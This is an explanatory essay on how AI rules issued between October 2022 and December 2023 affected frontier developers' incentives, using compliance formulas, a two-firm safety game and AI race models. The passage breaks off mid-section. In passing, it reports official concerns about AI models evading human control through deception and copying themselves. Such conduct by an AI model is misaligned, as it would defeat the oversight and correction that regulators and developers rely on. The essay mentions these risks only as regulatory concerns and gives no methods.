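# How AI regulation before 2024 affected the incentives to build frontier models

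## The rules that existed at the end of 2023

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known example in 2023 was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released that March. The same model could write essays and computer code, pass professional exams and hold a conversation. A handful of companies trained such models, and training one could cost more than $100 million.

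Between October 2022 and December 2023, the United States, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies) each issued, agreed or brokered AI measures, ranging from limits on chip sales to public promises by companies. It is much less clear whether those measures changed the incentives of developers, the companies that train frontier models. An incentive is the difference in gain that an actor expects between one course of action and another. A rule can carry penalties without changing that difference, so it helps to know first what the rules were and whom they bound.

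The political mood in 2023 favoured regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 as a year when safety was a top concern for many policymakers and OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models.

### What counted as a frontier model, and who built them

Officials had to define frontier models before they could write rules for them, and they produced several definitions. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 defined the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a threshold that rises whenever a better model appears. Their statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, also included some narrow systems that could do comparable harm.

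The White House had set a slightly higher threshold in July. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first company promises, commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, which included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out at the time that this excluded GPT-4 itself. When more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) based each one's threshold on its own best model, so a company well behind OpenAI could still be covered.

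The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued in October, uses another term, "dual-use foundation model". It defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples are helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Nobody can determine these capabilities from a plan to build a model, so in practice the order relied on the amount of computation used in training.

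The companies at one session of the Bletchley summit are a fair list of who built frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral was French, Google DeepMind was based in London but had an American parent, and the rest were American. Some were closer to the frontier than others. When President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of the American companies at the forefront of AI in May 2023, they invited only those of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba also trained large models. China's government joined the Bletchley Declaration, but *Safety Testing* names neither it nor any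 Chinese company.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers (also known as weights) that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one calculation on numbers that a computer stores in a form suited to fractions and very large values. For a language model there is a rule of thumb:

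training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

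A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. CSIS, for example, describes the training thresholds in American state bills as operations per second. Biden's order sets one threshold of 10²⁶ total operations for a model and another of 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at that second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

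The rules measure size by training compute partly for scientific reasons. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The curve is shallow, with ten times the compute cutting the error measure by roughly a tenth, but it held over many orders of magnitude, so compute gave a usable forecast of how good a model would be. Parameter count, the older measure, turned out to be misleading. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than was usual at the time, and it beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher for about the same compute.

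The other part is administrative. A developer has to secure its chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before anyone can test the model. Officials who want to hear about a model before it exists have few other numbers to ask for. Lawmakers adopted compute even though it is an imperfect proxy for capability, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations each year. A compute threshold, in the sense that became common after 2023, is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

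### Nine measures in fifteen months

A rule is legally binding if an authority can impose a penalty on those who break it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no penalty of its own for breach. The measures of the period, in order of date, were these:

| Measure and issuer | Date | Legally binding? | Did it touch frontier developers? | Main content | In force on 31 December 2023? |
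|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls (US Bureau of Industry and Security) | 7 October 2022; revision published 25 October 2023 | Yes | Indirectly, through the supply of chips to China | Licences for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Yes; revision from 17 November 2023 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) | 26 January 2023 | No | Only those that chose to use it | A method for finding and managing AI risks | Available as guidance |
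| AI regulation white paper (UK government) | 29 March 2023 | No | Barely; it dealt with uses of AI | Five principles for existing regulators | Policy, not law |
| Voluntary commitments (White House and 15 companies) | 21 July and 12 September 2023 | No | Yes, by name | Testing, security and public reporting | Promises in effect |
| Interim measures on generative AI services (Chinese regulators) | In force 15 August 2023 | Yes | Yes, if they served the public in mainland China | Duties on providers, with security assessments for some | Yes |
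| Executive Order 14110 (US president) | 30 October 2023 | On federal departments at once; on companies only after further action | Yes | Reports to government on very large training runs | The order, yes; the companies' duty, no |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7) | 30 October 2023 | No | Yes | Eleven actions for organisations building advanced AI | Available as guidance |
| Bletchley Declaration and testing statement (governments, with companies at the testing session) | 1–2 November 2023 | No | Yes | Cooperation on risk; plans for government testing | Promises in effect |
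| AI Act (European Union) | Political agreement December 2023 | Once enacted | Yes | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, among much else | No |

Of the nine, only the American chip controls and China's rules were both legally binding on companies and in force at the end of the year. Neither regulated the training of a frontier model itself, since the chip controls govern exports and China's rules govern services to the public. Biden's order addressed training and the AI Act covered the models themselves, but companies' duties under both had not yet begun. As of 31 December 2023, no government required a developer in California to obtain a licence, submit test results or give notice because of a model's size or capability, even for the largest training run in history.

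General law still applied to AI developers and occasionally constrained them. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against OpenAI, which took ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. But privacy law applies to frontier developers much as it does to any other company that handles personal data, and it has no category for dangerous models.

### Binding rules in force

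The oldest measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, added advanced chips and the computers that contain them to its control list, and required licences for goods destined for supercomputers and chip production in China. In the official notice, it listed its concerns as weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, highlights that the bureau mentioned AI as one of the things such chips make possible. The bureau tightened the controls a year later, with the same aim of limiting China's military capabilities (Bureau of Industry and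 Security, 2023).

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued rules that apply to companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover research and development that is not offered to the public.

### Agreed, but not yet applicable

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It bound federal departments from that day but did not itself oblige companies to report anything. Instead, it required the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days, a period that ended in late January 2024. The department sent out its first mandatory survey on 26 January, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2024). A note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the order's revocation on 20 January 2025.

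The AI Act was further from taking effect. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were a mass product, and legislators had to rework the draft to cover them. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* (2023) reported on the day Biden signed his order that the EU was still finalising the text. The Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that December. CSIS dates enactment to June 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. At the end of 2023, developers could anticipate those duties, which may matter for incentives, but no authority could yet enforce them.

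### Guidance and promises

The remaining five measures rested on consent. They differ a good deal in whom they addressed and how specific they were.

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI risk management framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI (NIST, 2023). Work on the framework began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces it to 2021 and to an instruction from Congress in a 2020 statute. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms and track them) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and how). Each organisation decides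 how much risk to tolerate, so a developer could follow the framework fully and still train any model it chose.

Other measures still referred to the framework. The White House gave it as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt under their July promises. Biden's order required NIST to write a companion for generative AI within 270 days. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and required officials to then take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. The voluntary guidance could therefore become law, but for the owners of power grids and hospitals rather than the developers of models.

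The White House commitments were voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This second group was more mixed and included Nvidia, which sold chips, and Scale AI, which supplied training data. The companies intended their promises on testing, security and disclosure to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the administration called the promises only a first step towards binding obligations.

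The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) grew partly out of the White House commitments. Whole passages match almost word for word, including the one on protecting model weights from insiders and the caveat that offensive cyber skills may have defensive uses. G7 leaders had set up the Hiroshima process at their summit in May 2023 (National Law Review, 2023), and the code appeared on 30 October, the day of Biden's executive order. It went further than the commitments in places. Its eleven actions include testing at several points in a system's life, monitoring for misuse after release, publishing risk management policies, and safeguarding personal data and copyright. The White House commitments covered the risk of models copying themselves, and the G7 code added the risk of models training other models.

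One sentence of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023) comes close to a limit on development. It calls on organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The G7 set no threshold for these risks and appointed nobody to decide when a system posed them. The code is voluntary guidance that universities, civil society groups, companies and public bodies may endorse, and it had no fixed list of signatories. The seven governments offered it for use while they worked on more lasting rules, and undertook to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it.

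British policy changed its emphasis during 2023. In March the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply these in their own fields, without a new statute or a new AI regulator. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, but said they would not do so if the voluntary version worked. The framework deliberately targeted uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. A medical device regulator could therefore act on a diagnostic chatbot, but no regulator had a particular remit over the training run behind it.

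The white paper is also the only one of the nine measures to present light regulation as an incentive in itself. Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, wrote in the foreword that the approach would encourage foreign AI businesses to set up in Britain, and pointed to £900 million of public money for computing, including a supercomputer able to run large AI models. The law firm Ashurst, in *United Kingdom*, still describes the regulator-led approach as the country's default.

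Seven months after publishing the white paper, the UK government hosted a summit on AI at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. In response, they undertook to cooperate, share evidence and build policies suited to each country's circumstances.

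The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the invited developers went into more detail. They backed testing new models before and after release, with governments playing a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happened. A British minister told Parliament that the government had also pressed developers before the summit to publish their safety policies. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The institute could get access to those models before release only if the developers agreed, because no British statute required them to provide it.

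## When a rule changes a developer's incentives

A developer might have let Britain's AI Safety Institute test its next model even without a statute requiring it, to keep ministers friendly or to delay legislation. Whether a rule or a request has any effect depends on how such benefits compare with the drawbacks of complying.

Take a developer with a finished model, which it can release today or after three months of tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that it expects to earn $50 million more by releasing today. That $50 million is its incentive to skip the tests, and a rule changes the incentive if it changes the size of the gap:

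change in incentive = (gain from A − gain from B, with the rule) − (gain from A − gain from B, without it)

Here A is releasing today and B is testing first. An expected penalty of $30 million for untested release reduces A's advantage over B from $50 million to $20 million. This weakens the incentive to skip testing, but the developer still releases today. An expected penalty of $60 million would reverse the decision. A fee that the developer must pay on every release, tested or not, gives it no added reason to test first. A's advantage stays at $50 million, unless the fee is so large that the developer gives up on release altogether.

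The gap that matters is the one the developer perceives. A penalty does not affect executives who have never heard of it or do not believe in it, while a law that is still a draft may affect them.

### A test for compliance

For a rule with a penalty, a developer that cares only about money complies when

cost of complying < (chance of enforcement × penalty) + value of market access lost

The product in brackets is the expected penalty. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on it, in which offenders weigh both the likelihood of conviction and the severity of the punishment. The last term is the profit a developer would forgo if breaking the rule shut it out of a country or lost it customers who insist on compliance. If exclusion is uncertain, that term needs its own probability.

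Suppose a rule requires three months of outside testing before release. The testing costs $20 million and the delay costs $60 million in profit, so complying costs $80 million. The penalty for releasing an untested model is $200 million, but the developer puts the chance of enforcement at 10 percent, which makes the expected penalty $20 million. Because that is less than the cost of complying, the developer breaks the rule. If the regulator would also keep an untested model out of a market worth $100 million in profit, the expected cost of breaking the rule rises to $120 million and the developer complies. Without that power, the regulator would need to raise the chance of enforcement above 40 percent or the penalty above $800 million to get the developer to comply.

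The cost of complying is easy to overstate, because the formula should include only costs beyond those the developer would have borne anyway. A rule requiring three months of testing costs nothing to a developer that already planned to test for that long, so the developer would comply even without a penalty. A three-month delay also costs a developer much less if all its competitors have to wait too.

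A developer can also avoid a rule instead of obeying or breaking it, for example by training a model just small enough to fall outside it or by releasing the product where the rule doesn't apply. If avoiding the rule costs less than complying, a larger fine mostly leads more developers to avoid it.

The voluntary measures of 2023 carried no legal penalty, so the right-hand side of the formula contains only reputation, the goodwill of officials and the threat of later legislation. All three are real incentives, but nobody can quantify them reliably, and they are more likely to be sufficient when a promise is easy to keep than when it is demanding.

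### Legally binding and constraining rules

A rule is constraining if it makes an actor behave differently than it otherwise would. Whether an authority can punish a breach is a separate question, and high compliance is not enough to show whether the rule changed behavior.

Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. Several researchers had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose their treaties, so a clean record may only mean that the treaty was easy to keep. They compared this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts about as few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals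 are a waste of money, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and his co-authors proposed looking at a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each is tempted to cheat on a deal to lower them. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The compliance test gives the same result for companies: the higher the cost of complying, the more a company must stand to lose by not complying.

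California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, may be binding without constraining developers much. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with monetary penalties for breach. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law changed little on its first day. Anthropic later added that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning those practices as models improve or competition intensifies. That argument holds up, even though a company has obvious reasons to praise a law that requires little change from it. A practice that is easy to keep now can become a substantial burden later, and the penalty then gives the company a reason not to drop it.

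A rule that is not yet in force, like the AI Act in 2023, can still constrain developers if they start adapting to it early.

### What a rule can move, and what outsiders can see

Rules on frontier models can act on at least six choices. Some of them leave public traces and others leave almost none.

| Choice | How a rule could move it | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training scale | A duty that starts at a given amount of compute makes a run just below that amount more attractive | Little; OpenAI published no compute figure for GPT-4 |
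| Speed | Required tests delay release | Release dates, but rarely the dates that the company had planned |
| Safety spending | Penalties for harm raise the return on safety work | Very little; companies seldom publish such budgets |
| Disclosure | A reporting duty makes silence costly | Everything the company publishes; reports to governments often stay confidential |
| Openness of weights | Liability for other people's misuse makes it riskier to publish a model's weights | Whether anyone can download them |
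| Place of release | Duties in one country make release there less profitable | Where a product is on sale, and since when |

Disclosure is by far the easiest response to study, so most of the evidence on the rules of 2023 is about what companies published. A new safety policy on a company's website is weak evidence that the company spent more on safety, and hardly any evidence on whether it trained a smaller model or trained it later.

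Even a visible change may have had nothing to do with the rule. Developers have their own reasons to test models, such as to satisfy customers and staff and to avoid scandal. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. To know whether the promise led to later tests, one would have to know what OpenAI would have done without it, a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

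The usual remedy is a comparison group, and Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provided an unusually good one. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of AI's effect on programmers, compares the weekly activity of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with that of users in France and Portugal before, during and after the loss of access. All three countries were under the same EU privacy law, and none has English as its main language. If Italian activity changed and French and Portuguese activity did not, the loss of ChatGPT is the likely cause. The comparison is still imperfect, since users in the three countries may differ in ways that the data do not capture. The method also measures only what happened to people who used the model, not whether OpenAI built its next model differently.

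Nearly every policy measure of the period involved the same few frontier developers, which leaves hardly any others to compare them with. The measures also came close together, three of them within four days. In the same year, ChatGPT's success brought investment into the industry on a new scale, which encouraged larger and faster training regardless of what governments did. If a developer changed course in November 2023, the timing alone would not show whether regulation was the reason.

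Researchers have the best chance of making a comparison when they study where companies release products, because one company may launch the same product in one country and hold it back in another. For developers' other choices, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a company's stated reasons or a practice that ends when the rule ends.

### An experiment on managers

An experiment avoids the problem of the counterfactual because chance decides who learns of a rule. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, ran one on American managers in August 2019. They collected 2,610 responses through an online survey company. They kept 1,245 managers in health care, retail and transport after removing non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and those who rushed or paid little attention.

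Every manager read a short text about AI in business. The control group's text mentioned concerns such as bias and safety but no regulation. Each of the other four groups read about a proposed general law (the Algorithmic Accountability Act), the plans of their own industry's regulator, existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, or California's new privacy act. All the managers then said how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would adopt AI for in the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

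The text about the general law lowered that number by 0.55, or 16 percent of the average. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.04 to 1.06, so the true effect could be tiny or about twice as large. The privacy act lowered the number by 0.44. The text about existing law lowered it by 0.62, the largest effect of the four, although it described no new rule. The managers who read it had been subject to negligence law for their whole careers, and a reminder was enough to change their plans. This supports the point that incentives depend on what people have in mind.

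The text about the industry's regulator had a smaller effect, 0.39, which was not statistically significant. Lee and his co-authors concluded that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than general ones. The results give weak support for this, because the gap between 0.39 and 0.55 is small next to the margins of error. Transport managers also read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation, so their version was not really about stricter rules.

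Managers who read about the general law also put 3 percentage points more of a hypothetical AI budget into developing strategy, up from an average of about 15 percent, and less into training staff. Reading any of the four texts led managers to rate safety as more important. None of the texts had a significant effect on plans for joint research, patents or new products across the whole sample. The fall in adoption was concentrated in firms with annual revenue below $10 million. A peer-reviewed version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the results for ethics and adoption.

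The experiment is decent evidence that news of regulation changes business plans, but weak evidence for the size or even the direction of the effect on frontier developers. It doesn't imply a 16 percent slowdown at OpenAI, for example. The answers are intentions, from a survey that took about seven minutes, a limitation that Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges. The paper also distinguishes companies that use AI from companies that produce it, and suggests that a rule could slow innovation in the first group while spurring the second to invest in neglected areas. A retailer can leave AI out of its stock control and carry on as before, whereas a frontier developer has no other product. The firms that reacted most also had revenues of less than a tenth of what a single frontier training run could cost in 2023.

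### Whom the rule binds

The compliance test considers only the developer, but developers often sell access to their models to other companies, which build products on them. A rule aimed at either company changes the other's incentives. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a safety rule can reduce safety as a result.

The game has two companies. A model maker first brings a general-purpose model to safety level b0. An application maker then adapts the model to a particular use, such as a medical chatbot, and raises its safety to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of its safety improvement multiplied by a cost coefficient, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Before the companies start, a regulator can set a floor, or minimum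 safety level, for either one.

Let revenue be 2 for each unit of final safety, split equally, and let both cost coefficients be 1. Each company then receives b1 in revenue:

model maker's profit = b1 − b0²

application maker's profit = b1 − (b1 − b0)²

The case with no rule can be solved backwards, starting with the application maker, which moves last and takes b0 as given. A marginal unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue and costs 2 × (b1 − b0), so it stops adding safety when b1 − b0 = 0.5. The model maker foresees that the application maker will add 0.5 whatever b0 is. Its own profit is then b0 + 0.5 − b0², which is highest at b0 = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

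Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the application maker alone. The market already delivers 1.0, but the rule lowers safety to 0.9 because the model maker now earns most by spending nothing on safety. If it spends nothing, the application maker, which would have stopped at 0.5 without the rule, must raise safety to 0.9 to stay in the market. This costs the application maker 0.81 and leaves it a profit of 0.09, which is better than leaving and earning nothing. The model maker collects 0.90 at no cost, compared with 0.75 before the rule. Any positive b0 up to 0.4 would waste its money, since final safety would still be 0.9, and above 0.4 it can earn at most the old 0.75.

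In this example, any safety floor for the application maker between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, because the model maker earns more by carrying on as before. A floor above 1.0 raises safety, but the application maker pays for it. At 1.1, the application maker's profit is zero, and the model maker contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the application maker in business.

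Suppose instead that the regulator sets minimum safety levels of 0.55 for the model maker and 1.1 for the application maker. The model maker goes only to 0.55. The application maker would prefer to stop at 1.05 but must reach 1.1. Each company improves safety by 0.55 at a cost of 0.3025 and earns 1.1 − 0.3025, or about 0.80. Safety is higher than it would be without a rule, and both companies earn more.

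| Floor | b0 | b1 (final safety) | Model maker earns | Application maker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 on the application maker | 0 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.1 on the application maker | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.097 | 0 |
| 0.55 on the model maker | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| 0.55 and 1.1 on the two | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

A restriction can make both companies richer because each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue from it, so without the restriction both do less than would suit them jointly. An informal agreement would not solve this. If they agreed on 0.55 and 1.1 without a law, the application maker, moving last, would stop at 1.05 and earn 0.800 instead of 0.798. The model maker can predict that it would then earn 0.748, less than if it had never agreed. A law makes the application maker's promise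 credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why firms sometimes call for regulation.

The paper proves both results for any costs of this squared form and any split that gives each company some revenue. In every such case, there is a floor just below the unregulated level that lowers safety when it applies only to the application maker, and there is a pair of slightly higher floors that benefits both companies.

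### How far to trust the result

The example above fixes the revenue split at half each. In the paper, the companies can bargain over the split once they know the floors, which weakens the effect. In the paper's worked case, revenue is 1 per unit, safety without a rule is 0.50 and the floor is 0.49. If the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the model maker's share rises from 50 percent to about 88 percent, and its investment falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. Final safety still drops to 0.49, but the model maker no longer abandons safety work.

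Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing firms that build on its product. A safety floor on those firms either changes nothing or raises total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. The order of events probably matters a lot. Tsoy's provider first decides how safe to make its AI model and then negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a model that saves its customers safety work. In Laufer and his co-authors' game, the companies settle the split beforehand, and once the floor determines final safety, the model maker gains nothing from additional effort. Real contracts contain some of both, though prices for access to a model change often, which is closer to Tsoy's version. I would therefore treat backfiring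 more as a possibility that depends on the contract than as a general law.

Both models also depend on the assumption that customers will pay for safety. If they will not pay for a certain kind, neither company supplies any without a rule, so a floor cannot reduce it. Customers pay for a chatbot that gives accurate answers and does not insult them, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. The worry that a rule will backfire therefore applies more to ordinary product safety than to the catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley, which Tsoy expressly leaves out.

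Another result from Laufer and colleagues is more relevant to those risks. In a second version of the game, the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. When a rule applied only to the application maker, the model maker in their simulations put all its money into performance and left safety to the application maker. That is tolerable if the application maker can make the product safe, but a company that rents access to a model can filter its answers and cannot remove dangerous knowledge from the weights.

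Finally, the game requires two companies, but OpenAI made both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so it had no other company to leave the work to for its best-known product. Both papers also assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor perfectly, which no regulator of frontier models could do in 2023.

### Uses or models: the choice in 2023

European governments argued over this question in the last weeks of the AI Act negotiations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), a meeting on 9 November ended two hours early after member states objected to any regulation of foundation models (also called general-purpose models). Germany, France and Italy had reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies.

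The three governments then wrote in a joint paper that the act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to a Reuters report quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Makers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct. TechInformed reported that they would also have to publish information about each model in a model card, because the governments believed the risks lay in applications.

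In the game's terms, this proposal put a floor on the application maker but none on the model maker. Requirements well above normal practice would have raised safety, mostly at the expense of the companies that built applications. Requirements slightly below normal practice could have given model makers a reason to do less about safety. In the example, the model maker's profit rises either way, from 0.75 to 0.90 under the weak floor and to about 1.10 under the strong one. Companies that built models therefore had a commercial reason to favour such a proposal, whatever they believed about risk.

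There are good reasons to regulate uses as well as models. A model that checks grammar and a model that screens patients need different standards, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use in advance. A safety floor on the model maker alone also lets a careless application maker add no safeguards. The agreement of December 2023 put duties on both. How closely it resembles the pair of floors in the example depends on whether the duties on model makers require a level of safety or mainly paperwork.

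The British and American measures fit the game less well. Britain's white paper set no new safety floor for anyone. A developer could meet the reporting duty planned in Biden's order however safe or unsafe its model was, so the order could change b0 only if officials or the developer's own managers acted on the reports.

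## Competition between developers and the rules that could slow it

A company that holds a model back for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down only if its rivals did.

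Such remarks carry no risk for the speaker, but the situation they describe is coherent. Economists have built several models of races in which every developer wants safety but hurries anyway. The models differ in how a rule could change that.

### Cutting precautions to arrive first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of this competition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

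A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

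s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams dislike each other half as much, they take full precautions.

All of these teams care about avoiding disaster. In the two-team case, a law that forced both to take full precautions would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, and keep its chance of winning at one half. Neither team can achieve this alone, because the team that adds precautions first mainly increases the other's chance of winning.

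Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 percent when both teams know each other's. Teams that know they are weak take risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes risks. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the other team.

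### When sanctions help and when they get in the way

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a rule against cutting corners would be worth having. In their model, two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating their best move, and the researchers work out which behaviour spreads.

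Suppose the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, and an unsafe developer reaches it 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (s = 1.5). Two safe developers split the prize, and what each earns per unit of time is counted as 1. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, 1.5 times as fast, if it avoids a setback. Its expected earnings per unit of time are therefore 3 times its probability of avoiding one.

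| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | about 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | about 0 |

At 60 percent, both developers are better off if both are safe than if both cut corners, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, which is the argument for regulation. At 90 percent, safe behaviour spreads without a rule. At 20 percent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so a rule that enforced precautions would make both poorer.

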